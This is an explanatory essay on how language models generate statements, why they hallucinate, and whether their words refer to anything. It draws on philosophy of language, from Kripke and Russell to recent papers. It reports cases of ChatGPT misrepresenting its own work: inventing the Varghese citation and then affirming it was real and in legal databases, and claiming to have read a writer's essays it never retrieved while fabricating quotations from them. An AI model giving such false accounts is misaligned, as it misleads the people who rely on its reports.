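# Whether language models are committed to the truth of what they say, and what this does to shared facts

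## How a language model comes to make a statement

A large language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to follow a given passage. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models that their makers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of their output describes the world, including dates, doses, court rulings and the capitals of countries. Many of these statements are true, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the models are committed to the truth of what they say.

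*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) uses "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as its example of an ordinary answer from Claude. A second example, from a court case, is the citation "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", which ChatGPT produced for Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer working on a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. It refers to a 2019 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, on page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series, but no such ruling exists. The judge in Schwartz's case noted that the appeals court's clerk had found no party named Varghese since electronic filing began there in 2010 (Castel, 2023, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*).

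The true sentence and the invented citation came out of the same kind of machinery.

### One token at a time

The program first cuts the text it receives into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common English words mostly stay whole, but the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers becomes 27 tokens in an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). The network then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In the textbook's illustration, after "So long and thanks for", "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text.

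A language model produces answers in the same way. Answers tend to follow questions in the training text, so the token "Charles" is probable after "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?", and "Darwin" is probable after "Charles".

Developers can adjust how the next token is drawn. Always taking the most likely token gives dull, repetitive prose, while drawing from the unadjusted probabilities sometimes produces one of the many very unlikely tokens. A lecture from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* course illustrates the second problem with "The city of Paris is accordion Tuesday gravel." The usual compromise is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A temperature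 below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, whether or not they lead to a true sentence.

The same loop can explain the invented citation in the court case. Once a legal citation has reached "925 F.", a series number such as "3d" is almost certain to follow, and then a page number. Hundreds of page numbers each have a small probability, and the draw picks one of them. The model was therefore almost certain to produce a well-formed page number, though the chance of its being 1339 was tiny. Castel's findings fit this account rather well, since the details that follow a pattern were mostly right and those that have to be looked up were wrong. The year matches the volume, as the real case at that citation, *J.D. v. Azar*, also dates from 2019. Two of the three judges named on the invented opinion do sit on the Eleventh Circuit, though the third sits on the Fifth. The docket number has the right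 form but belongs to a different case.

The same loop produced the follow-up answers. In the transcript reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the user asks whether Varghese is a real case. ChatGPT's answer is yes, and its answer to a further question is that Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main legal databases, both hold the case. Schwartz told the court that he "just never thought it could be made up."

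### What the training objective rewards

The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text, compare its estimates at each position with the token that really comes next, and adjust the network's numerical weights so as to shrink this sum:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. Each term is a penalty, which is larger when the network gave the actual next token a lower probability. The penalty is 0.82 (using natural logarithms) if the text continues with "all", which the network gave a probability of 0.44, and 2.53 if it continues with "that", which it gave 0.08. The sum contains only these penalties, so truth affects it only through what people wrote.

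Suppose "The capital of Spain is" occurs 100 times in the training text, 97 times before "Madrid" and three times before "Barcelona". The total penalty is lowest for a model that gives Madrid a probability of 0.97. Here the most likely answer is also the true one. Now suppose "The capital of Australia is" also occurs 100 times, 60 times before "Sydney" and 40 times before "Canberra", the right answer. The penalty is lowest, at about 67, for a model that gives Sydney 0.6. A model that gave Canberra 0.95 would have a penalty of about 182, and training would push it back towards the mistake. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 makes the mistake more likely, raising Sydney's probability from 0.6 to 0.98.

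Real models use far more than five preceding words, so the problem in the example is less severe for them. In text that reads like an atlas, "Canberra" nearly always follows, and a model that distinguishes an atlas from casual chat will give it a high probability there. On matters that many people write about, most of what they write is correct, so likely text is often true. Likely text and true text differ where writers share a misconception. They can also differ where the correct fact is rare in the training text or is worded inconsistently, as *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes from earlier work.

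Cleaning every falsehood out of the training text would not close the gap. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved this by using the language model as a test of validity. Call the set of plausible true texts $V$ and the set of plausible false ones $E$, and let the model "accept" a text when it gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$. Then try this test on an even mixture of true texts and randomly chosen false ones. The result is:

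$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The left side is the share of the model's output that is false. The term $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid?") is the share of texts that the test misclassifies, and $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. If someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, no pattern separates the right date from the other 364, so the test fails, and a model that produces a date will usually produce a wrong one. In a simplified setting, the rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in training. If a fifth of birthdays occur once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Capitals recur constantly, and models rarely get them wrong. A program that only output "I don't know" would make no errors, but it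 would be very bad at predicting text.

The one-off bound explains wrong birthdays better than it explains invented citations such as Varghese. Kalai and Vempala (2023), who first derived the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once, and they gave references to books and articles as an example. Invented citations therefore need some further cause. A good candidate is that citations combine a very regular form with arbitrary details, though nobody has proved it for this case.

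Such output is usually called a *hallucination*, meaning a fluent, specific statement by a model that is false or names something that does not exist. The word is a poor one, since the model need not have anything like a perceptual experience. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions a rival definition, on which a hallucination is output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. That definition counts a lucky guess at a birthday as a hallucination even though it is true, and excludes the false statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" if the model picked it up from sixty careless sentences. The usual definition is better if the concern is truth. Under it, whether a sentence is a hallucination depends on the world as well as on the program, so the sampling steps alone cannot settle it.

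### Post-training and tools

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes as "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". When asked for the capital of Spain, a base model may well continue with a second quiz question, because quiz questions often come in lists.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first continue training on example questions paired with good answers, using the same penalty formula, until the model is likely to follow a question with an answer. People then compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more probable. A newer stage uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code, and rewards the answers that pass. In these later stages, the feedback applies to a whole response, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*.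 RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives an example in which a post-trained model called Tülu 3 receives an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Tülu 3 returns a complete statement naming George W. Bush and giving his dates in office, whereas a base model would just continue the sentence.

Post-training adds a pressure that the original formula lacks, because raters and automatic checks can reward correct answers. How strong that pressure is depends on what the raters like and on whether a wrong guess scores lower than an admission of ignorance, which it doesn't on most tests. The assistant still writes one token at a time. Many recent models first generate a long stretch of working, then generate the answer from text that includes it.

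Web search and other tools change the text that the loop starts from. The model generates a request in an agreed format, such as a search query. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues from there. If the input includes an encyclopedia entry on Spain, "Madrid" becomes even more probable. If it includes an empty result from a case-law database, the statement that the case could not be found becomes probable. Kalai and colleagues count retrieval and tool use among the measures that reduce hallucination.

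A model can also produce text that describes using a tool it has not used. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had given ChatGPT links to her essays and asked for help choosing among them. ChatGPT produced praise for the essays, a statement that it was reading "every word", and lines presented as quotations from them. It had not retrieved the essays, and Guinzburg had not written the lines.

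### More than prediction?

Pretraining minimises a language model's prediction error, but this doesn't show that the model only predicts text, or that it is confused to talk of a chatbot describing things or getting them right. Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for inferring from this training objective that predicting tokens is all the system does, and so that it cannot reason or do anything else sophisticated. The inference leaves out post-training, which optimises for other things. Also, the objective that shaped a system isn't a full description of the system. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but a full description of the heart has to include that it pumps blood.

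Researchers trained a small network called Othello-GPT only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. Other researchers then found that they could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to "flip" a square, the network's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. Learning to predict moves had produced something that works like a map of the board, though later work suggests that it may be a large collection of local rules of thumb rather than a single consistent method.

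*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) argues that appealing to next-token prediction alone leaves straightforward questions without clear answers. For example, next-token prediction produced both the Madrid and the Varghese statements, so that description cannot explain why only one is true. Nor does it follow from the description that a model does not reason or keep track of facts. Whether a given model does either has to be determined by studying trained systems.

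### Content and force

A station clerk tells a traveller, "The last train leaves at nine." A language teacher has a class repeat the same sentence, and a friend asks whether the last train leaves at nine. All three cases have the same *content*, that the last train leaves at nine, which is true or false depending on the timetable. They differ in *force*, which is what each person does with the content: the clerk asserts it, the class recites it, and the friend asks about it. If the last train in fact left at eight, the stranded traveller could complain about the clerk but not about the class, because only the clerk asserted the content.

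Stone and Stojnić rely on this kind of separation. They argue that a chatbot's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary English meaning and is true, and they leave aside whether Claude means anything by it. A reader can accept this and still not know whether the output resembles the clerk's sentence or the class's.

The pair of outputs therefore raises three questions. The first is whether the words refer to anything. "Madrid" can refer to a city if a model's words can refer at all, which depends on one's theory of reference. No case exists for "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" to refer to, though lawyers and a judge spent weeks looking for one. The second is whether anyone vouches for the words. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the court filing under penalty of perjury without having read any of the cases it cited, and the court imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two men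 and their firm. The program that had supplied the citation and then confirmed it faced no comparable penalty. The third is whether anything in the system favours true statements over equally fluent false ones. The pretraining formula does so only where likely text is true, so the answer depends on how much post-training and tools add, and on what the network has developed internally during training.

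## Do the words in a model's output refer to anything?

*Reference* is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. "Madrid" on a road sign refers to a city. If the wind scratched the same letters into a beach, they would refer to nothing, although a walker might read them as a name. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot's "Madrid" is more like the sign or the scratches. Because marks that stand for nothing can't be false, this disagreement affects whether a chatbot's output can be false.

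### The octopus

The best-known sceptical argument is a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and starts sending the replies itself, and it handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the islander at the other end, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

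*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) sets out two definitions on which the argument behind the story depends. *Form* is any observable realisation of language, such as ink marks, bytes or movements of the mouth. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus has access only to form, and form alone does not reveal what it is related to. The octopus therefore cannot learn meaning, and neither can a language model trained only on text.

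The argument's prediction about behaviour turned out to be wrong. Current chatbots give usable advice about bears, partly because their training text includes what a great many people have written about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. Good advice doesn't prove that a chatbot's words refer to anything, but the argument also has a gap. It concerns what a system can *learn*, and Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that whether the system's words refer is a separate question. For example, a typist who knows no Hungarian can type a Hungarian sentence about Budapest, and the sentence will be about Budapest.

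### The argument from intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. If both premises are true, a chatbot's output is meaningless, including a sentence like "Madrid is the capital of Spain".

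The argument that meaning depends on a speaker's intentions starts from ambiguity. A woman, Sita, sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else in the room can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If "bat" took its meaning from the scene, or from the most sensible interpretation available to her listeners, her sentence would be true. So her intention must be part of what makes "bat" mean the animal.

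Other words depend on the speaker in less obvious ways. Sita says "Malik is quite tall" about a 130-centimetre five-year-old. The sentence is true if she is comparing him with other boys of five and false if she is comparing him with people in general, and her intention determines which comparison applies. A speaker's intention can even determine which conventions apply, since "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that every use of every word needs a speaker's attitudes to settle its meaning, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. These attitudes needn't be conscious. An *implicit* intention, in their sense, is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, as when Sita's thought about the animal leads her to say "bat".

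One argument that models lack even implicit intentions starts from how they work. The tokeniser cuts up text for efficiency, not meaning. The letters of "bat" get the same vector (the list of numbers that the network works on) whether they refer to the animal or the club. The same type of network can process images, proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers marks them as language. When someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about the F train, whereas a model, on this argument, has stored only which tokens tend to occur together.

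The point about "bat" fails for these models. The word enters the network as a single vector, but every layer then adjusts that vector to fit the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić describe how training separates two senses of "racket". Predicting "serve" and "fault" pulls the representations of some occurrences in one direction, while predicting "din" and "banging" pulls others in another. They also cite studies that found fine-grained word senses in trained networks. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that separating two senses is not the same as intending one of them. They would be right, but their own notion of an implicit intention requires only an internal representation that explains the output. A state that tracks the animal sense of "bat" and causes the network to produce the word looks like a candidate for such an intention, unless one assumes from the start that a network's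 states can't represent anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that chatbot output *seems* meaningful and that people learn from it, and they explain this with what they call *ersatz* meaning. Suppose an ant crawling over sand leaves a trail that, by chance, looks like Sita's sentence. A reader automatically treats it as though a competent English speaker had written it, while knowing that nobody did. Readers do the same with a chatbot. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the output is "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly", the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, since that interpretation is relevant and likely to teach them something. The paper itself includes an example of learning from a chatbot, since its figure for the average height of a five-year-old boy, 102 to 109 centimetres, comes from ChatGPT.

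Pretence explains how a reader gets a belief out of meaningless marks, but not why the belief is so often true. Ant trails would be a useless source on the heights of children, however charitably one read them. A chatbot is a better source because its network learned from the written results of people who had measured children. The case that a chatbot's words refer to things starts from the same fact.

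### Chains of use

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that what a name refers to depends on its history. Someone names a person or thing, others learn the name from them, and later speakers refer to the same person or thing because their use of the name traces back to that first naming. They can do this even if they know very little about it. A speaker whose only belief about Einstein is the false one that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein.

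Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to models with a story about a logic student called Luke. Luke has just read an article consisting of one sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and he texts the news to a friend. Some ants at a picnic happen to form the same words in the sand. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke's one substantive belief about Peano is true only of Gödel, and he has never met Peano and couldn't tell the two men apart. His use of the name still refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Ordinary nouns can work like this too. People who can't tell an elm from a beech still say something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech.

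Suppose a language model trains on Luke's article and produces Luke's sentence. According to the octopus argument, the model's training text is only form. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the inputs are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of referential use". As Luke's case shows, a word's history can fix what it refers to even when the person using it has no access to that history.

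Their conclusion is modest, because a word's history helps a model refer only if the model belongs to the community that uses the word, and they say they have no decisive argument about whether it does. They offer a thought experiment about Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is a text screen controlled by his brainwaves. Izzy learns to hold fairly normal conversations, and most people would presumably accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. His case is good evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. But Izzy has a human mind, so the case can't show that a system without one could refer.

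Kripke added that whoever takes over a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to use it as a name for a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models can't meet it either, because they have no intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a thick version of the condition from a thin one. The thick version requires speakers to intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, and Luke's case refutes this version. The thin version requires only an implicit intention to go along with their community's use, which even small children have. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

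Kripke's example of naming a pet aardvark "Napoleon" may support less than he took from it. It shows that a new intention can break the chain linking a name to its bearer, but not that the chain needs an intention to hold when nobody is trying to break it. A model that produces "Napoleon" in a paragraph about Waterloo isn't giving the name to something new. Stone and Stojnić go further and deny that the aardvark's owner has reused the emperor's name at all. On their view, the owner has coined a new word with the same spelling, which is why "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about both the emperor and the aardvark.

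The philosopher Steffen Koch has argued that names in a model's output inherit their reference from the training text, much as Kripke described. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay in the magazine nonsite.org, objects that training uses the text only as data about word sequences, not as sentences about anyone, just as a researcher might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy. But the comparison breaks down because the model, unlike the researcher's count, produces the word again, and does so because people used it. The essay also relies on ChatGPT's own answers about how it works, which are poor evidence about the nature of reference.

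### Meaning as a low bar

Stone and Stojnić set out the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the output is meaningful. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent, deny that chatbots lack intentions. Stone and Stojnić accept that the output is meaningful and that chatbots lack intentions, but deny that meaning requires intentions, for people as well as machines.

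Their evidence includes slips of the tongue. A trivia contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae instead says, "Rats belong to the family felidae," and loses the point. The contestant didn't intend to say "rats", but the word still meant rats and the sentence was false. A hospital mix-up illustrates the same point. A doctor glances at his watch, points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The watch has stopped, and the patient he has in mind has swapped rooms with another. A nurse who gives the medication to the wrong patient at the wrong time can fairly claim to have followed his instructions.

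Stone and Stojnić argue that the mechanism of speech, rather than the speaker's intention, determines which word someone has produced. Psychologists describe a mental store of words in which each entry has links to a concept, to grammar and to sounds. A concept activates several entries at once, and the most active one sets off the movements of speech. That entry determines which word the person has produced, and the word's meaning comes with its history. "Racket" for the sports equipment goes back through French to Arabic, while "racket" for a noise is a Middle English coinage. On this account, a trained network likewise selects among items that it acquired from meaningful uses, so its output consists of English words with their ordinary meanings. Stone and Stojnić compare the network to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves although the program has no intention of following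 the rules, and they call meaning in this sense a "low bar".

This account handles Sita's bat as well as the intention theory does. She selected the entry for the animal, so her sentence was about the animal, regardless of what her listeners could see. The "rats" case is therefore a better test, because the selected word differs from the intended one and the meaning follows the selected word. This refutes the idea that each word needs its own intention behind it. It doesn't refute the weaker idea that words mean something only when they come from the sort of being that generally has intentions, even if these sometimes misfire, since contestants and doctors generally do mean what they say.

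Words like "tall" are harder for Stone and Stojnić to explain. They hold that rules of discourse fix what context-dependent words stand for, and their best evidence concerns pronouns. People find this sentence odd: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." The parallel structure makes "her" refer to Reagan, even though Thatcher would make sense and is obviously who the speaker had in mind. If intentions fixed what pronouns refer to, the sentence should not sound odd. Their paper gives less evidence for similar rules about "tall" and mostly refers readers to earlier work. With chatbots, though, the conversation usually supplies the comparison that "tall" needs, as when a user asks whether 130 centimetres is tall for a boy of five. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves set aside outputs that are "piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt". That is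 a large concession, since nearly everything a chatbot produces is a reply to a prompt.

### Libraries, librarians and Marion Starlight

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines *bibliotechnism*, the view that models are like libraries, which pass on what people have written, rather than librarians, who have thoughts about it. On this view, a model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, so any meaning in its output must derive from the meaning of human text. It is easy to accept that a photocopy gets its meaning this way. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty copier by accident, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet.

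Models, however, write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs to explain how such sentences could have meaning. One program picks single words at random from its training text. Each word it copies refers, but if it produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words would be in that order only by chance, and they judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing. Another program takes a human sentence and swaps in a different name, giving "Plato was born in 1564". That is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Language models, they argue, preserve something richer, which they call *intelligibility*, the possibility that someone could understand the text by the conventions of the language. Whether a model's output is intelligible depends on whether its training text was. New sentences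 can therefore inherit from the training text both their words and the "glue" that binds them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If the training text were otherwise the same, a model trained on English* would have the same weights and output as one trained on English. They conclude that the model responds to statistics, not to intelligibility. The premise seems right, but it is compatible with the view that what a word refers to depends on its causal history. In Hilary Putnam's "Twin Earth" story, which Mandelkern and Linzen retell, people on two planets use the word "water" in indistinguishable ways, but it refers to different liquids because the planets contain different liquids. Similarly, the words of two identical models could refer to different things if the models had different histories.

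New names trouble Lederman and Mahowald more. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But nobody in the training text had called him "Marion Starlight", so the name can't have inherited its reference from human use.

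Perhaps the relevant human intentions are those of the prompter or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the prompter's intentions are needed, because a random process could produce the same prompt by chance, and they think the reply would still refer to Robespierre. They find the reader the most promising candidate, but a theory that lets readers confer meaning has trouble with a frog that croaks only on nights before rain and makes a sound like "rain". The frog isn't speaking English, even though people could learn about the weather from it.

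If models had intentions of their own, the puzzle would disappear. *Interpretationism*, a theory of mind, could allow this without supposing that models are conscious. On this theory, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour in a way that is accurate, widely applicable and easy to use. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names provide some evidence that models have intentions in this sense. Stone and Stojnić present Lederman and Mahowald as making a stronger claim than they do, namely that the name can refer *only* if GPT-4 intended it to.

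Stone and Stojnić reply with another case of confusion. A friend plays the same game and writes the same words about Marion Starlight, but has muddled the history and has Paul Barras in mind. They say the text is still about Robespierre, so the friend's intention didn't fix the reference, and GPT-4 doesn't need such an intention to refer. This is less convincing than the "rats" example. Barras helped to overthrow Robespierre and outlived him by decades. If the friend explained, "I meant Barras," many people would say that the text was about Barras and got him badly wrong, just as Luke's text was about Peano. The description also doesn't single out Robespierre very well, since most of it fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day.

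The puzzle is sometimes easier for more recent models. If the working a model generates before its answer includes the name "Robespierre" and a decision to replace it with "Marion Starlight", the new name can get its reference from the old one.

### Reference from training and design

While the accounts so far start from words, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, start from what goes on inside the network. They note that people use "grounding" for several things, including links from words to sensory images, to other words, and to a database. All of these connect one representation to another, which leaves open how any of them connects to the world. Only *referential* grounding, the link between a representation and the thing it represents, answers that question. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding answers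 it but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

They account for the link itself with *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that explain what a mental state is about by what it is for. On these theories, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, as smoke does about fire, and if it has the function of carrying that information because some process of selection kept it for doing so. For example, certain neurons in the visual system respond to edges, and evolution kept them because detecting edges was useful. The second condition makes error possible. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, these neurons fire where there is no edge, and so they misrepresent what is there. Smoke without fire doesn't misrepresent anything, because smoke wasn't selected to carry information about fire.

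Coelho Mollo and Millière think that models can meet both conditions. Text carries information about the world its writers live in, so a network that learns from text gets that information at second hand, as most people do about enriched uranium. The selection condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next token is a task about text alone. They argue that post-training can meet it. If raters judge answers purely on how truthful they are, an answer's success depends on how the world is. Training then favors internal states that carry the right information, and those states acquire the function of carrying it. In a 2026 summary of their account, they add, more tentatively, that prediction alone may give internal states this function in tightly constrained domains such as board games, where networks like Othello-GPT keep track of the board.

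The example with the raters is deliberately simplified. Real raters also reward answers for being helpful, polite or agreeable, so a state that helps the network please them may have the function of tracking their tastes, not the population of Peru. Lederman and Mahowald raise a different objection, that a base model has had no such training, yet its text seems just as meaningful as a chatbot's. This counts against making post-training a condition for words to refer, and less strongly against treating it as one way for internal states to acquire content. What a word refers to can differ from the content of the states behind it. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a network's states may divide up the world in partly "alien" ways that don't match human concepts. "Madrid" in the output could then refer to Madrid even if no single state behind it did.

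Rhee accepts much of this but thinks that describing reference as a word "hooking onto" a thing is too simple. People judge that someone is referring to Paris from a pattern of abilities, such as telling Paris in France from Paris in Texas, answering questions about it and accepting corrections. Rhee calls this pattern a *referential profile* and suggests that models may have a derivative version, which training has built from the traces that human practice leaves in language. Reference would then be a matter of degree, which would explain why a model seems to refer more securely to a famous city than to an obscure person.

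Besides selection by training, a function could come from designers' intentions, as *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues. A thermostat's display of "The temperature is 70.3 F" is true or false because people designed the thermostat to state the temperature, even though it has no intentions itself. When a bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to the right customer even though no employee had him in mind. On this view, ChatGPT's output is also true or false, because ChatGPT was designed to produce true and relevant sentences.

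Stone and Stojnić argue that the makers of a thermostat decided what each reading would mean, whereas nobody at OpenAI decided what information a given reply should express. But the bank's message suggests that a general intention can be enough to give words meaning. Lederman and Mahowald raise a more awkward problem for explaining meaning by designers' intentions. If one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, it would be strange for the same text to mean something when the chatbot produced it and nothing when the other model did. Designers' intentions give a decent explanation of why a false answer is a fault in a product like ChatGPT, but they are a less plausible explanation of why its words mean anything.

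### Names for nothing

None of this covers the Varghese citation, because the invented case name refers to nothing. Other parts of the citation do refer, including the airline's name. The volume and page number lead to *J.D. v. Azar*, but nobody would say that the lawyers' filing was about that case. The sentence "The judges in Varghese sided with the passenger" might be false, or it might fail to say anything.

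Many philosophers who follow Kripke hold that a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence says. If the name has no bearer, it contributes nothing, and it is hard to see how the sentence could be true or false. Yet "Varghese does not exist" seems both true and worth telling a judge, even though the name has no bearer.

Bertrand Russell avoided the hole in *On Denoting* (1905). His example was "The present King of France is bald." Russell took this to claim that exactly one person is now King of France and that he is bald. Nobody is King of France, so the claim is false. He treated ordinary names as descriptions in disguise, so the same method applies to them. Let $R(x)$ mean that $x$ is a ruling that matches the Varghese citation, and $P(x)$ that the judges in $x$ sided with the passenger. The sentence then says:

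$$\exists x\,\big(R(x) \land \forall y\,(R(y) \rightarrow y = x) \land P(x)\big)$$

On Russell's analysis, "The judges in Varghese sided with the passenger" means that exactly one ruling matches the citation and that its judges sided with the passenger. No ruling matches, so the sentence is false, and "Varghese does not exist" is true. Russell's method also separates two things an opposing lawyer might mean by "The judges in Varghese did *not* side with the passenger." The sentence is true if it denies the whole claim, and false if it means that there is such a ruling and its judges ruled against the passenger.

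Luke's use of "Peano" is a problem for Russell's theory that names are descriptions, because the only description Luke has fits the wrong man. The theory suits legal citations better, since a citation is more or less a description, giving a name, a court, a year, and a volume and page number. But it isn't purely a description. If a lawyer mistypes one digit in citing a real case, colleagues still take the citation to refer to that case, while a strict Russellian would have to say that it describes nothing.

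Alexius Meinong, an Austrian philosopher whose views Russell was attacking, held that some objects have properties even though they do not exist. The golden mountain is golden, though there is no such mountain. On this view, Varghese is a nonexistent ruling. If the invented opinion sides with the passenger, then "The judges in Varghese sided with the passenger" is true, and ChatGPT's false statement was its later claim that Varghese is a real case. Russell replied that by this reasoning the *existing* golden mountain must exist. Later followers of Meinong answer that existence is not a property an object can get from its description.

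Meinong's view is attractive for fiction, where people want to say that Sherlock Holmes is a detective, but it fits legal research poorly. Someone who reads a summary of a ruling assumes the ruling exists. If the ruling is invented, Meinong's view puts the mistake in the wrong place, because it counts the summary as true and only the follow-up answer as false. Under Russell's analysis, the first sentence a lawyer might rely on is already false.

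### What "false" means on each view

"Sydney is the capital of Australia" and the sentence about Varghese are both mistakes, but the theories describe them differently.

| View | "Sydney is the capital of Australia" | "The judges in Varghese sided with the passenger" |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions are necessary (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | The output says nothing. The reader's interpretation of it is false. | The output says nothing. The reader's interpretation concerns a ruling that does not exist. |
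| History of use (Mandelkern and Linzen) | The names go back to a real city and a real country, and the sentence is false of them. | No history leads back to a ruling. Calling the sentence false takes a further theory, such as Russell's. |
| Conventions without intentions (Stone and Stojnić) | The English sentence is false, whatever produced it. | The words have their ordinary meanings, but the source is spurious. |
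| Selection by training (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | If training selected a state to track capitals, that state misrepresents Australia's. | A state that should track real rulings may have misfired, as edge detectors do in an illusion. |
| Designers' purposes (*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*) | The sentence is false, and the device has failed at its purpose. | The device has failed at its purpose, like a thermostat that displays a temperature for a room that isn't there. |

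All of these views, except the one that intentions are necessary, place the mistake in the output or in the system that produced it, which is a reason to prefer them. Stone and Stojnić observe that people who fault ChatGPT for inventing sources already assume that its better answers could refer to real ones. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that such critics are only going along with a pretence, but the pretence would then have to do everything that ordinary meaning does, including determining which city readers should look up, which court they should telephone, and whether the answer was wrong. Readers can call the words false in this way without deciding whether anyone vouched for them or whether the program made a statement in producing them. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit could look for a party named Varghese without knowing what, if anything, ChatGPT had meant by the name.

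## Does describing the world require a commitment to getting it right?

A printed railway timetable describes when trains run and can be wrong, although a sheet of paper has no commitment to being right. But people wrote the timetable, and other people complain when a train doesn't turn up. Several philosophers have argued that if nobody did such things, the marks on the paper would describe nothing. If they are right, the content of a chatbot's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" also depends on commitments, though not necessarily the chatbot's own.

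### The same sentence with and without a speaker behind it

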